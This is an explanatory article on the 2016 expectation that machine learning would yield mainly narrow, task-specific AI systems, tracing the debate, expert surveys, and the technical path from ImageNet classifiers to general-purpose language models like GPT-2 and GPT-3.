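# The expectation that machine learning will mainly produce narrow, specialised systems

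## What was predicted, and what is a narrow AI system?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its rules from data, whereas in older methods programmers wrote the rules. In 2016 many leading researchers expected the field to advance through systems built for single tasks, such as recognising speech, labelling photographs or driving a car. The forecast appears in the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), which came out of Stanford University in September, and the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the White House released in October. Both groups of experts considered general, human-like machine intelligence distant and focused on the risks of particular uses.

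Many of the best-known AI products of 2026 are each built on a single model that does many kinds of work, so the forecast of mainly narrow systems was wrong in some respect. A few definitions are needed to state what was predicted and where the prediction failed.

### Models, narrow systems and general intelligence

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical structure that turns an input into an output, in a way set by adjustable numbers called parameters. The White House report compares a model to a box with knobs on the front. Training means turning the knobs until the box scores well on a measure that its builder has chosen. For example, a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins gathers past log-ins, labels each one in hindsight as fraudulent or legitimate, and splits the collection in two. It trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. If the model does well on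 log-ins that were not in its training data, practitioners say that it generalises. The word can mislead, because the model has generalised only to new log-ins and still cannot read a letter or play chess.

That fraud detector is a narrow system. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from 75 experts, defines narrow AI as AI specialised for one task or a few very similar ones. "Specialised system" means the same thing. The report also distinguishes a model from a system, which is the whole product, including one or more models and the interface, filters and other parts that make them useful. In its example, the ChatGPT app is a system, and GPT-4 is the model inside it.

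GPT-4 was a general-purpose model, meaning one trained model that can do many different kinds of task or that developers can adapt to do them. It could hold a conversation, translate, summarise long documents and write short computer programs. The line between general-purpose and narrow AI is not always sharp. Bengio's group counted AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because it predicts the structures of various biological molecules, even though this work falls within a single field. They also counted any product whose specialised model was derived from a general-purpose one, so a tool that looks narrow to its user may be built on a general-purpose model.

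Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger idea than general-purpose AI. It means a system at least as capable as a person across nearly all cognitive tasks. "General-purpose" describes how many kinds of task a model can attempt, while AGI also sets a standard for how well it must do them. AlphaFold 3 meets neither condition, since it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract. GPT-4 is general-purpose but falls short of AGI. In May 2024, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could solve textbook problems in mathematics and science. Most also agreed that it could not reliably avoid false statements or develop entirely novel complex ideas.

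An imagined example of AGI is a single system that could replace a competent tax lawyer, a structural engineer and a historian, and learn another profession as readily as a person would. Researchers disagree about whether anything built so far qualifies. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 of them. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough. Because the poll was small and run by a trade outlet, it shows little beyond the fact that researchers disagree.

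### The two forecasts of 2016

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, began in 2014 with a plan to assess the field every five years for at least a century. The computer scientist Peter Stone led its first panel, whose seventeen members came from universities, company laboratories, law and economics. The founders modelled AI100 on a study that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's learned society, ran in 2008 and 2009. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) recounts that the AAAI group was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and of any large-scale loss of control, so the outlook of 2016 had a precedent.

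Stone's AI100 panel asked how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. It covered eight areas of life, including transport, healthcare, education and policing, but excluded military uses. The panel wrote that existing technologies were "highly tailored to particular tasks" and that each application typically required years of specialised research and its own careful construction. It expected substantial growth "in similarly targeted applications", including more self-driving cars, diagnostic tools and physical help for the elderly. It found that no "general purpose" AI existed and saw "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", reasoning that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to soon.

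In one place the panel went further, writing that a race of superhuman robots was neither on the horizon nor "probably even possible". IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* singles out that sentence as surprising from AI researchers, because it declares their own field unable to reach such a goal. This criticism slightly overstates the panel's claim, which included the word "probably". Nothing else in the forecast depends on the remark, and the panel offered no argument for it in its summary or overview.

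The White House document came from a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, the body that coordinates American federal science policy. It distinguished narrow AI, which handles specific areas such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition, from general AI, which it called "notional". Narrow AI had made remarkable progress, according to the document, but a "broad chasm" seemed to separate the two, and decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow solutions had made little headway. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were very unlikely to show broadly applicable intelligence at the human level within 20 years. The committee concluded that long-term worries about such machines should have little influence on current policy.

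A footnote in the White House report summarises the reasoning. It describes narrow AI as a collection of separate problems, which engineers solve with a shared toolkit plus some algorithms specific to each problem. Because each application seemed to need methods of its own, nobody had extended a narrow solution to general competence. Another footnote describes the field's history of over-optimism. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

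The AI100 panel wrote about 2030, and the White House's 20 years run to 2036, so nobody can yet give a final verdict on their predictions about human-level machines. But ten years of development have already tested their predictions about how the field would get there. The 2016 White House report had a term for a system that does one thing and another for a system that matches people at everything, but none for a model that does many things, some of them badly.

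### Four claims in one forecast

The 2016 expectation bundles together four claims:

1. Developers must build each application separately.
2. Skill at one task carries over little to other tasks.
3. Systems with lasting goals of their own are not near.
4. The risks to plan for are therefore those of particular applications.

Neither document sets out these claims in this form, and the support for them is uneven. The AI100 panel says nearly word for word that systems are built separately, and the White House footnote on toolkits agrees. The White House text is more explicit about carry-over, warning readers not to infer a broad range of abilities from success at one task. The statement about lasting goals comes from the AI100 panel. Both documents draw the conclusion about risk.

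Some of these claims could be false while others are true. If one model learned to do a thousand tasks but pursued nothing unless a user asked it to, the claims about separate construction and weak carry-over would be false, but the claim about goals would still be true. The conclusion about risk is the most vulnerable of the four because it depends on the other three and on the unstated premise that a system without goals of its own can only do the kinds of harm associated with the job it was built for. That premise is reasonable for a fraud detector but much less obvious for a model that will attempt whatever its user asks.

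### The case for the expectation, and a reply

At a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Fortune, 2016). Ng argued in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that almost all the economic value of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, still came from supervised learning. In supervised learning, every training example carries the correct answer, so progress on a task is limited by the supply of labelled examples. He saw no realistic path from supervised learning to a threat to humanity, and he complained that the fear was already leading policymakers to spend resources on an imaginary threat while job losses received too little attention.

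Ng also acknowledged that his argument would no longer hold if there were a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, which is far more plentiful than labelled data. He hoped for one but said that nobody could predict when it would come, a more cautious position than the Mars comparison suggests. A year later he was still making that comparison. He also applied the claim of separate construction to customers, telling an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that a company could not simply download an open-source package and apply it to its problem, because AI needed customising for each business.

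Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company iRobot and later sat on the AI100 panel, gave a much longer timescale. He wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that malevolent AI was no worry for "the next few hundred years". He argued that people see a machine do one thing well and credit it with the understanding a person would need to do it. Deep learning could sort pictures of cats from other pictures without any grasp of what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It also did not give a machine intentions. He used iRobot's robot vacuum cleaner, the Roomba, as an example. It finds its way round rearranged furniture, avoids falling down steps, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors no longer pick up the sound of grit. Yet it treats a person as another obstacle and does not know that houses exist. Brooks guessed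 that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

The Roomba is a persuasive example of a narrow system. Brooks's estimate that human-level AI is several hundred years away is harder to defend, and he weakened it himself by citing a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts in the study did no better than laypeople, which Brooks took to show that everyone was guessing. If so, his own estimate deserves no more weight than the others.

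Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, another member of the panel, was more moderate. He told Inverse that programmers did not yet know how to get from "narrow, highly engineered systems", such as the programs that won at *Jeopardy!* and Go, to one system that works across a broad range of tasks. He said current systems routinely failed an eighth-grade science test. He thought it reasonable to consider malevolent AI on a scale of 50 to 100 years or more.

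In the autumn of 2016, Etzioni made the argument in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline stating that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. Superintelligence here means an intellect that far exceeds people's in virtually every domain. He was arguing against the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger widely known. He cited a survey of AI researchers in which 67.5% put superintelligence more than 25 years away, a span he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

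Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They argued that his survey could not support his headline, because he had asked respondents only when they expected superintelligence, not whether they thought it dangerous. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Bostrom's case rested on the difficulty of controlling a machine that pursues an objective more intelligently than the people who specified that objective, so it did not require superintelligence to be close. Dafoe and Russell added that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than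 a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The Rutherford story shows only that eminent people can be wrong, and Simon's chess prediction shows that they can also be too optimistic. The point about the survey is much stronger, and Etzioni did not rebut it in his published response. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous insult to Bostrom, maintained that data should decide such questions, and wrote that "time will tell". Dafoe and Russell did not dispute that the systems of 2016 were narrow. They objected to the inference that if more general machines are far off, there is no need to plan for them. Yampolskiy later made the same point, arguing that if making such machines safe takes longer than making them, a long wait is a reason to start early.

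### What the surveys asked and found

Expert opinion was more divided than either 2016 document suggests. Ten years earlier, at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, organisers had asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and another 41% were "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that poll alongside their own, which they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. These are the median answers:

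| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

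Participants in the AGI conferences, who were committed to the goal and made up the largest group, strongly influenced the combined figure of 2040. The most-cited authors are the better guide to the mainstream, although only 29 of them replied. Their median of 2050 fits Etzioni's result well, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out. It fits the White House letter less well. On a straight line between their 10% year and their 50% year, the chance by 2036 is a little over a quarter. The definitions differ and the interpolation is rough, but few people would call that chance "very unlikely". However, 28 of the 170 respondents were much more sceptical and ticked "never" when the survey asked for the year of a 90% chance.

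Müller and Bostrom also asked what the long-run effect on humanity would be if such machines arrived. The most-cited authors gave, on average, a 13% chance that it would be bad on balance and a further 8% chance that it would be an existential catastrophe. Across all respondents, the averages were 13% and 18%.

The survey closest in time to the two reports is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for which Grace and colleagues questioned AI researchers in 2016. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061, according to Nautilus. The later date does not mean that researchers had become less optimistic since 2013, because doing every task better than people is much harder than doing most jobs as well as they do.

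The organisation AI Impacts has since repeated the survey. Its 50% year was 2059 in the 2022 round, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2060 for the 2022 round. The expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 over eight years. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, so they predate nearly two years of development. The median researcher's estimate of the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

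These dates are less certain than they look. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 respondents for the analysis. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which it drew its sample. The wording of the question matters even more. Portfolio reports that the 50% year moved from 2042 to 2098 when the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

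## Why did specialised progress look likely in 2016?

Most of the celebrated systems of 2016 relied on supervised learning, and nearly every step of that method tied the system to one task. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest in naming the objects in photographs, is a convenient example because its organisers and winners documented their work.

### Building an image classifier

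The work starts with the choice of a task. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the contest's organisers started with ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted under 21,841 concepts, and picked 1,000 categories, none of which contains another. In 2012 they replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. Programs entered in the contest then had to distinguish breeds such as the affenpinscher and the Airedale, and "dog" was not an available answer.

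To collect labelled examples, the organisers queried image search engines for each category, in several languages, and paid workers on an online marketplace to confirm that each picture showed the right object. Several people voted on each image, with more votes for hard categories such as Burmese cats. From 2012 the training set held 1,281,167 images, between 732 and 1,300 per category. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

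All this labour only produced a name for the object in each photograph, so even a closely related task on the same photographs needed a new round of human work. When the organisers added a contest in locating the object as well as naming it, one worker drew a box round an object, a second checked the box, and a third checked that nobody had missed another object of the same kind. By 2012 the organisers had boxes for 523,966 of the training images.

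The builder then fixes the set of possible outputs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet, the neural network from Microsoft Research that won the 2015 contest. ResNet takes in a square of 224 by 224 pixels and ends in a layer of 1,000 scores, one per category. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. No setting of the parameters can make this layer produce a French translation, because none of its outputs stands for a French word. It also has no output for "none of these", so a photograph of a tax form still gets the name of some object in the list. The National Science and Technology Council pointed out a related weakness, which was that people could construct pictures that looked like random noise but that an image classifier would label as a particular object with high confidence.

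The builder also needs an error measure. Each ImageNet photograph has one label, even if it shows both a strawberry and an apple. For fairness, the organisers let each system name five categories per photograph and counted it correct if any of them matched the label. The "top-5 error" is the share of test photographs for which none of the five matches. Only the ability to name those objects improves a system's score on this measure.

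Top-5 error changes in jumps, so builders train networks using a smoother measure that rewards a high probability for the correct label. Kaiming He and his colleagues trained their networks from scratch on batches of 256 images, changing the parameters slightly after each batch. They did this up to 600,000 times, or about 120 passes through the training set. Someone who used the same method to build a network for another task would have had to start again.

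Finally, the organisers tested each entry on 100,000 photographs whose labels they kept secret. These came from the same kinds of source as the training images and belonged to the same 1,000 categories, so a good score showed only that a network could classify more photographs of that sort. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reported that models seemed to get part of their accuracy from features specific to ImageNet, which people do not notice and which may not help elsewhere.

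### Images, speech and Go

Within those limits, progress was very fast. These are the winning entries, with figures from Russakovsky and colleagues up to 2014, from He and colleagues for 2015 and from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for 2017:

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (now known as AlexNet) | 16.4% |
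| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The winners of the ImageNet classification contest in 2010 and 2011 relied on visual features that researchers had designed by hand. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was a University of Toronto neural network with 60 million parameters that learnt its features directly from the pixels. By 2014 almost every team used similar networks. The organisers retired the contest after 2017 because there was little left for it to measure.

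The White House report compared the fall in error rate from 26% to 3.5% with a human rate of 5%. The human figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute, with an error rate of 5.1%. A second person, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet as the first to beat the human rate, but *Batch Normalization* had already reported an error rate of 4.82% in early 2015 and cited a rival's 4.94%.

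People and networks also failed on different pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues found that about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem. The more practised human never made this kind of error. Most of that person's errors came from confusing breeds and species or forgetting that a category was on the list. A network described as "better than human" was therefore better at a test that rewards memorising 1,000 category names.

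Speech recognition seemed to reach the human level a year later. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested a Microsoft system on two sets of recorded telephone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk freely. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. In the version of the paper revised in February 2017, the system's error rate was 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. The researchers obtained the human scores by adding the recordings, without comment, to the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm.

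The system was elaborate and built for speech. Several networks matched short stretches of sound to thousands of phonetic states, using a 100-number summary of each speaker's voice. A language model with a vocabulary of 30,500 words then helped to produce 500 candidate transcripts, and further networks re-ranked them. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), researchers at IBM argued that Microsoft's estimate of human error was rather high and ran their own transcription test. They concluded that machines were far from matching people on CallHome and had not yet matched them on Switchboard, though nobody disputed that machines had come close there.

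The most famous success of the year came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. One of its networks proposed promising moves. DeepMind trained it first on positions from the games of strong human players, then in games against earlier versions of itself. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of showing correct answers. Another network estimated which side would win from a given position, and a search procedure used both networks to look ahead. The inputs included quantities that matter only in Go, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones, and AlphaGo had no way to represent a chess position or a business decision.

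An explainer from the Brookings Institution concludes that for a long time a win at a board game revealed "very little" about strategic ability elsewhere. Both players can see the whole board and agree on what counts as winning. In most strategic situations, people have only part of the information and may disagree about the goal. A program that learns from outcomes also needs a person to define the outcome.

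Results in images, speech and Go all suggested that researchers could make progress by finding a task with a clear score, gathering a lot of data and training a large network on it. It was reasonable to expect this method to work for many more tasks, one at a time.

### Skill that did not carry over

The forecast also depended on evidence that a system trained for one task was of little use for another. Some of this evidence came from very small changes in the task. The recordings available for training speech systems resembled Switchboard, so CallHome tested the systems on a kind of conversation that was scarce in their training data. The IBM researchers found that machines lost more accuracy from Switchboard to CallHome than expert transcribers did. In Microsoft's figures, people and machine lost about the same amount, so the size of the effect depends on whose transcribers are used for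 comparison.

Games gave a clearer case. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) compared several learning systems on altered versions of Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. One version shifted the paddle, another put a wall in the middle of the screen, and a third made the player juggle several balls. The objects still moved as before, and a person who can play the standard game has no trouble with these versions. A3C, one of the best game-playing methods of the time, transferred poorly to them. It learns to map the screen directly to a move, with no built-in assumption that the screen contains objects that cause things to happen, so a shifted paddle produces screens unlike those it trained on.

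Kansky and colleagues worked for a company called Vicarious and had their own alternative to promote. Their system, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects, handled the altered games without further training. But it relied on a separate vision program to find the objects, so part of the problem was solved before learning began. Their evidence that standard networks transferred badly is easier to accept because it agrees with earlier work by other groups.

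Training the same network on one task after another leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses an old skill as it acquires a new one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, after training a small network on one set of addition sums and then on another.

A model with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how learning a second task can erase the first. Suppose the first task needs *a* + *b* to equal 2, and the second needs *a* to equal 4. Both parameters start at zero. On the first task, both affect the error equally, so training raises them by the same amount and stops at *a* = 1, *b* = 1. On the second task, only *a* affects the error, so training raises it to 4 and leaves *b* at 1. The sum is now 5, and the model can no longer do the first task, because the second round of training did not penalise errors on it.

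Yet *a* = 4 and *b* = −2 would satisfy both tasks, and training on both together would find those values. Forgetting is therefore a problem with learning tasks one after another, and does not show that a single network cannot do both. The remedies available in 2016 used a lot of computing resources. A builder could keep all the old examples and mix them with the new ones, or use a method called progressive networks, which freezes the old network and adds a new one, connected to it, for each task. Kansky and colleagues point out that the number of parameters in progressive networks grows with the square of the number of tasks, so ten times as many tasks need about a hundred times as many parameters.

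*One Model To Learn Them All*, a 2017 paper by Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues at Google, describes a single network that learnt to classify ImageNet photographs, caption images, recognise speech, analyse the grammar of English sentences and translate between several pairs of languages. The network had separate components for images, sound and text, joined to a shared core. Tasks with little training data benefited from being trained alongside the others, and tasks with plenty of data lost little or nothing. Training on photographs even helped somewhat with grammar, which is hard to explain unless the two tasks share some useful computation. But the combined model still fell well short of the best specialised systems in image recognition and translation, so anyone who needed a good translator in 2017 had reason to build one separately.

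### What the "no free lunch" theorem proves

A mathematical result can seem to make specialisation unavoidable. The "no free lunch" theorem for supervised learning, which David Wolpert published in 1996, states that no learning method beats any other on unseen cases when one averages over every possible task. Suppose that a learner has finished training and two inputs remain that it has never met, each with a true answer of yes or no. There are four possible pairs of true answers, all equally compatible with the training data. The table gives the number of correct guesses for two different learners:

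| True answers | Learner guesses yes, yes | Learner guesses yes, no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two possible guesses also average one right out of two. Whatever a learner does with its training data, it has to choose one of these four guesses, so on average it does no better than guessing by coin flip. With more unseen inputs the table gets longer, but the average stays at half.

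The average gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and almost all labellings are chaotic. In most of them, moving a photograph of a cat by one pixel is as likely as not to change the right answer. Real tasks are much more orderly. If "yes, yes" has a 70% chance of being true and each of the other rows has 10%, the first learner in the table gets 1.6 right on average, while the second still gets only 1. A method that does well on one real task therefore need not do worse on another, and it doesn't follow from the average that every task needs its own system.

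The theorem also applies to narrow systems. ResNet would do no better than guessing if its accuracy were averaged over every possible way of labelling photographs. It succeeds because the labels people care about follow patterns, such as edges forming shapes and shapes forming objects. If one method can exploit those patterns across 1,000 categories, the theorem alone does not rule out that it could also exploit patterns shared by several tasks.

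There was already evidence that tasks have patterns in common. Kaiming He and colleagues built their entries in other contests on the networks they had developed for classification. On COCO, a separate collection of photographs, the deeper networks improved object detection by a relative 28%. This was transfer within vision, and it still required labelled examples of the new task. The theorem could not settle how far such sharing could extend, so experiments were needed.

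### The White House report's reason

The National Science and Technology Council had a more practical reason to expect narrow systems: each application seemed to need its own methods. This was only partly true of the systems of 2016. Microsoft's speech recogniser needed phonetic states and voice summaries, and AlphaGo needed a search procedure suited to a board game. But two of the networks inside the speech recogniser followed designs from image recognition, one of which was ResNet. In a later example given by the Brookings Institution, OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning algorithm at the core of a robotic hand that manipulates a cube and a program that plays the video game Dota 2. The council also called machine learning "a more general approach to finding solutions for many different problems". It attributed the progress since about 2010 to more data, better algorithms and faster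 computers, none of which is specific to a single application.

In 2016 researchers were already taking methods from one field to another, more freely than the council's footnote suggests. The trained networks did not move with the methods, and each had fixed outputs and a skill learned from one set of labelled examples. The strongest technical support for the forecast was the expense of producing new labels for every task, which pre-training on unlabelled text would soon greatly reduce.

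## How did work on language produce general-purpose models?

The White House report of 2016 listed translation as a narrow task. But language differs from the other items on that list because so much other work takes the form of text. Summaries, legal arguments and computer programs are all text, and so are requests for them. Researchers found that a model trained only to predict ordinary writing gained some ability at many such tasks without labelled examples.

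### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a passage. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are common words or fragments of words.) In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of text, compare its prediction at each point with the word the writer used, and adjust the parameters to make that word more probable. The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

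Builders measure the error with a quantity called the loss. For a text of *n* words it is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first word, *p*₂ the probability that it gave to the actual second word after seeing the first, and so on. In other words, the loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Lowering the loss therefore means making real text more probable.

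A page might list English words, each followed by its French translation. After "bread", a model that has learned no French might give the right word, "pain", a probability of 0.01, which is a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of only about 0.1. A model could learn that every second word is French and rule out the English ones, but it cannot get near 0.9 without having learned which French word means "bread". Training that lowers the loss on such pages has to teach the model some translation, though nobody set translation as a task.

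Real web pages contain less tidy versions of this list. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) found English articles that quoted a French politician and then translated the quotation, or that remarked on the French word for perfume. Such passages are rare, so they have little effect on the average loss. If 10 words in a text of 1,000 are translations, learning to translate lowers the loss by 4.5 on each of those 10 words, but lowers the average across the text by only 0.045. Spelling and grammar affect nearly every word, which may be one reason small models pick up common patterns and miss the rarer skills.

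Predicting text also removed the restriction to a fixed set of answers. ResNet could only choose among 1,000 categories. The model that Radford and his colleagues built outputs a score for each of 50,257 tokens, which can be combined to form any text. The instruction can also be text, so a user can switch from translating to answering questions by changing the input, without changing the network.

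### GPT-2: many tasks, done badly

By 2018 researchers were pre-training language models and then fine-tuning them, or training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They no longer had to design a new network for each task, but they still needed thousands of labelled examples for each one.

In February 2019, Radford and colleagues presented OpenAI's GPT-2, an attempt to do without those examples as well. It had 1.5 billion parameters and used the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that can draw on all the earlier words in a passage when it predicts the next. The researchers did not want to assume which tasks the model would be given, so they collected about 8 million varied web pages by following links that Reddit users had voted up. They then tested GPT-2 on standard tasks without any further training.

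In one test, GPT-2 read a passage and answered a series of questions about it. It scored 55 out of 100, compared with 89 for people, and matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. But its method was often crude. For example, it tended to answer "who" questions with a name from the passage.

To get a summary, the researchers ended a news article with "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that people put before a short version of a long post. The summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human ones, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. But the score fell to 15.0 without the cue, so a few characters of text had been enough to indicate the task to the model.

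GPT-2's ability to translate surprised the researchers most, because they had removed non-English pages from its training data. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly a five-hundredth of what earlier projects had used to learn translation from unpaired text. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French to English on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human versions. The best system that learned without paired sentences scored 33.5. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent.

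GPT-2 therefore made labelled examples and separate training unnecessary for attempting a task, but they still produced better results. The researchers called its performance without fine-tuning "far from use-able", and anyone who needed machine translation in 2019 was still better off building a dedicated system. The effect of size was encouraging. The full model answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, but that was 5.3 times as many as the smallest version, which had 117 million parameters.

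### The scaling laws

In January 2020 another OpenAI group measured the effect of size more carefully. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When neither data nor training time was in short supply, the loss followed a simple formula:

*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

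Here *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. At 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.30, the same as if the model had given every actual next word a probability of 10%. At 3 billion it gives 2.19, which corresponds to about 11%. The loss falls reliably but slowly, and on this formula halving it takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

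Two other findings bear on the 2016 forecast. The researchers could change the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss, provided that the total number of parameters stayed the same. Progress on one kind of text also carried over to others. When they tested the models on books or encyclopaedia articles, which differed from the training text, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in step with the loss on the training text.

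The scaling laws offered an alternative to years of specialised research on each application, since a laboratory could enlarge one design and estimate in advance how far its loss would fall. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra computing power to make the model larger. With ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about five times larger, trained on about twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that parameters and data should instead grow at about the same rate. This correction did not overturn the broader finding that loss falls predictably with scale.

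### GPT-3: learning from the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested whether it could pick up a task from the prompt, the text that a user gives a model to continue. A "zero-shot" prompt held only an instruction, a "one-shot" prompt added one solved example, and a "few-shot" prompt usually added between 10 and 100. The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, and the researchers called this way of picking up a task "in-context learning".

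| Task | Instruction only | One example | Several examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Translating English to French (BLEU) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| Answering trivia questions (% right) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Removing stray symbols from between the letters of a word (% right) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring words spelled backwards (% right) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

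GPT-2 was also given example pairs when it scored 11.5 from French to English, so the fair comparison is with GPT-3's few-shot score of 39.2. Size does not explain the whole improvement, because GPT-3's builders, unlike GPT-2's, left foreign text in the training data, and about 7% of the words were not English. GPT-3's score exceeded 35.0, the best published result the researchers could find for a system trained on paired sentences, but they suspected that better systems existed. From English to French, GPT-3 scored 32.6, far below the best such result of 45.6.

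On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples of each task in its prompt. A fine-tuned version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, averaged 69.0 after training on 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. In practice, this made the claim that developers must build each application separately much weaker. A developer could now get a rough classifier by writing a few dozen examples in an afternoon instead of collecting a labelled dataset and training a model, though the best classifiers still required both.

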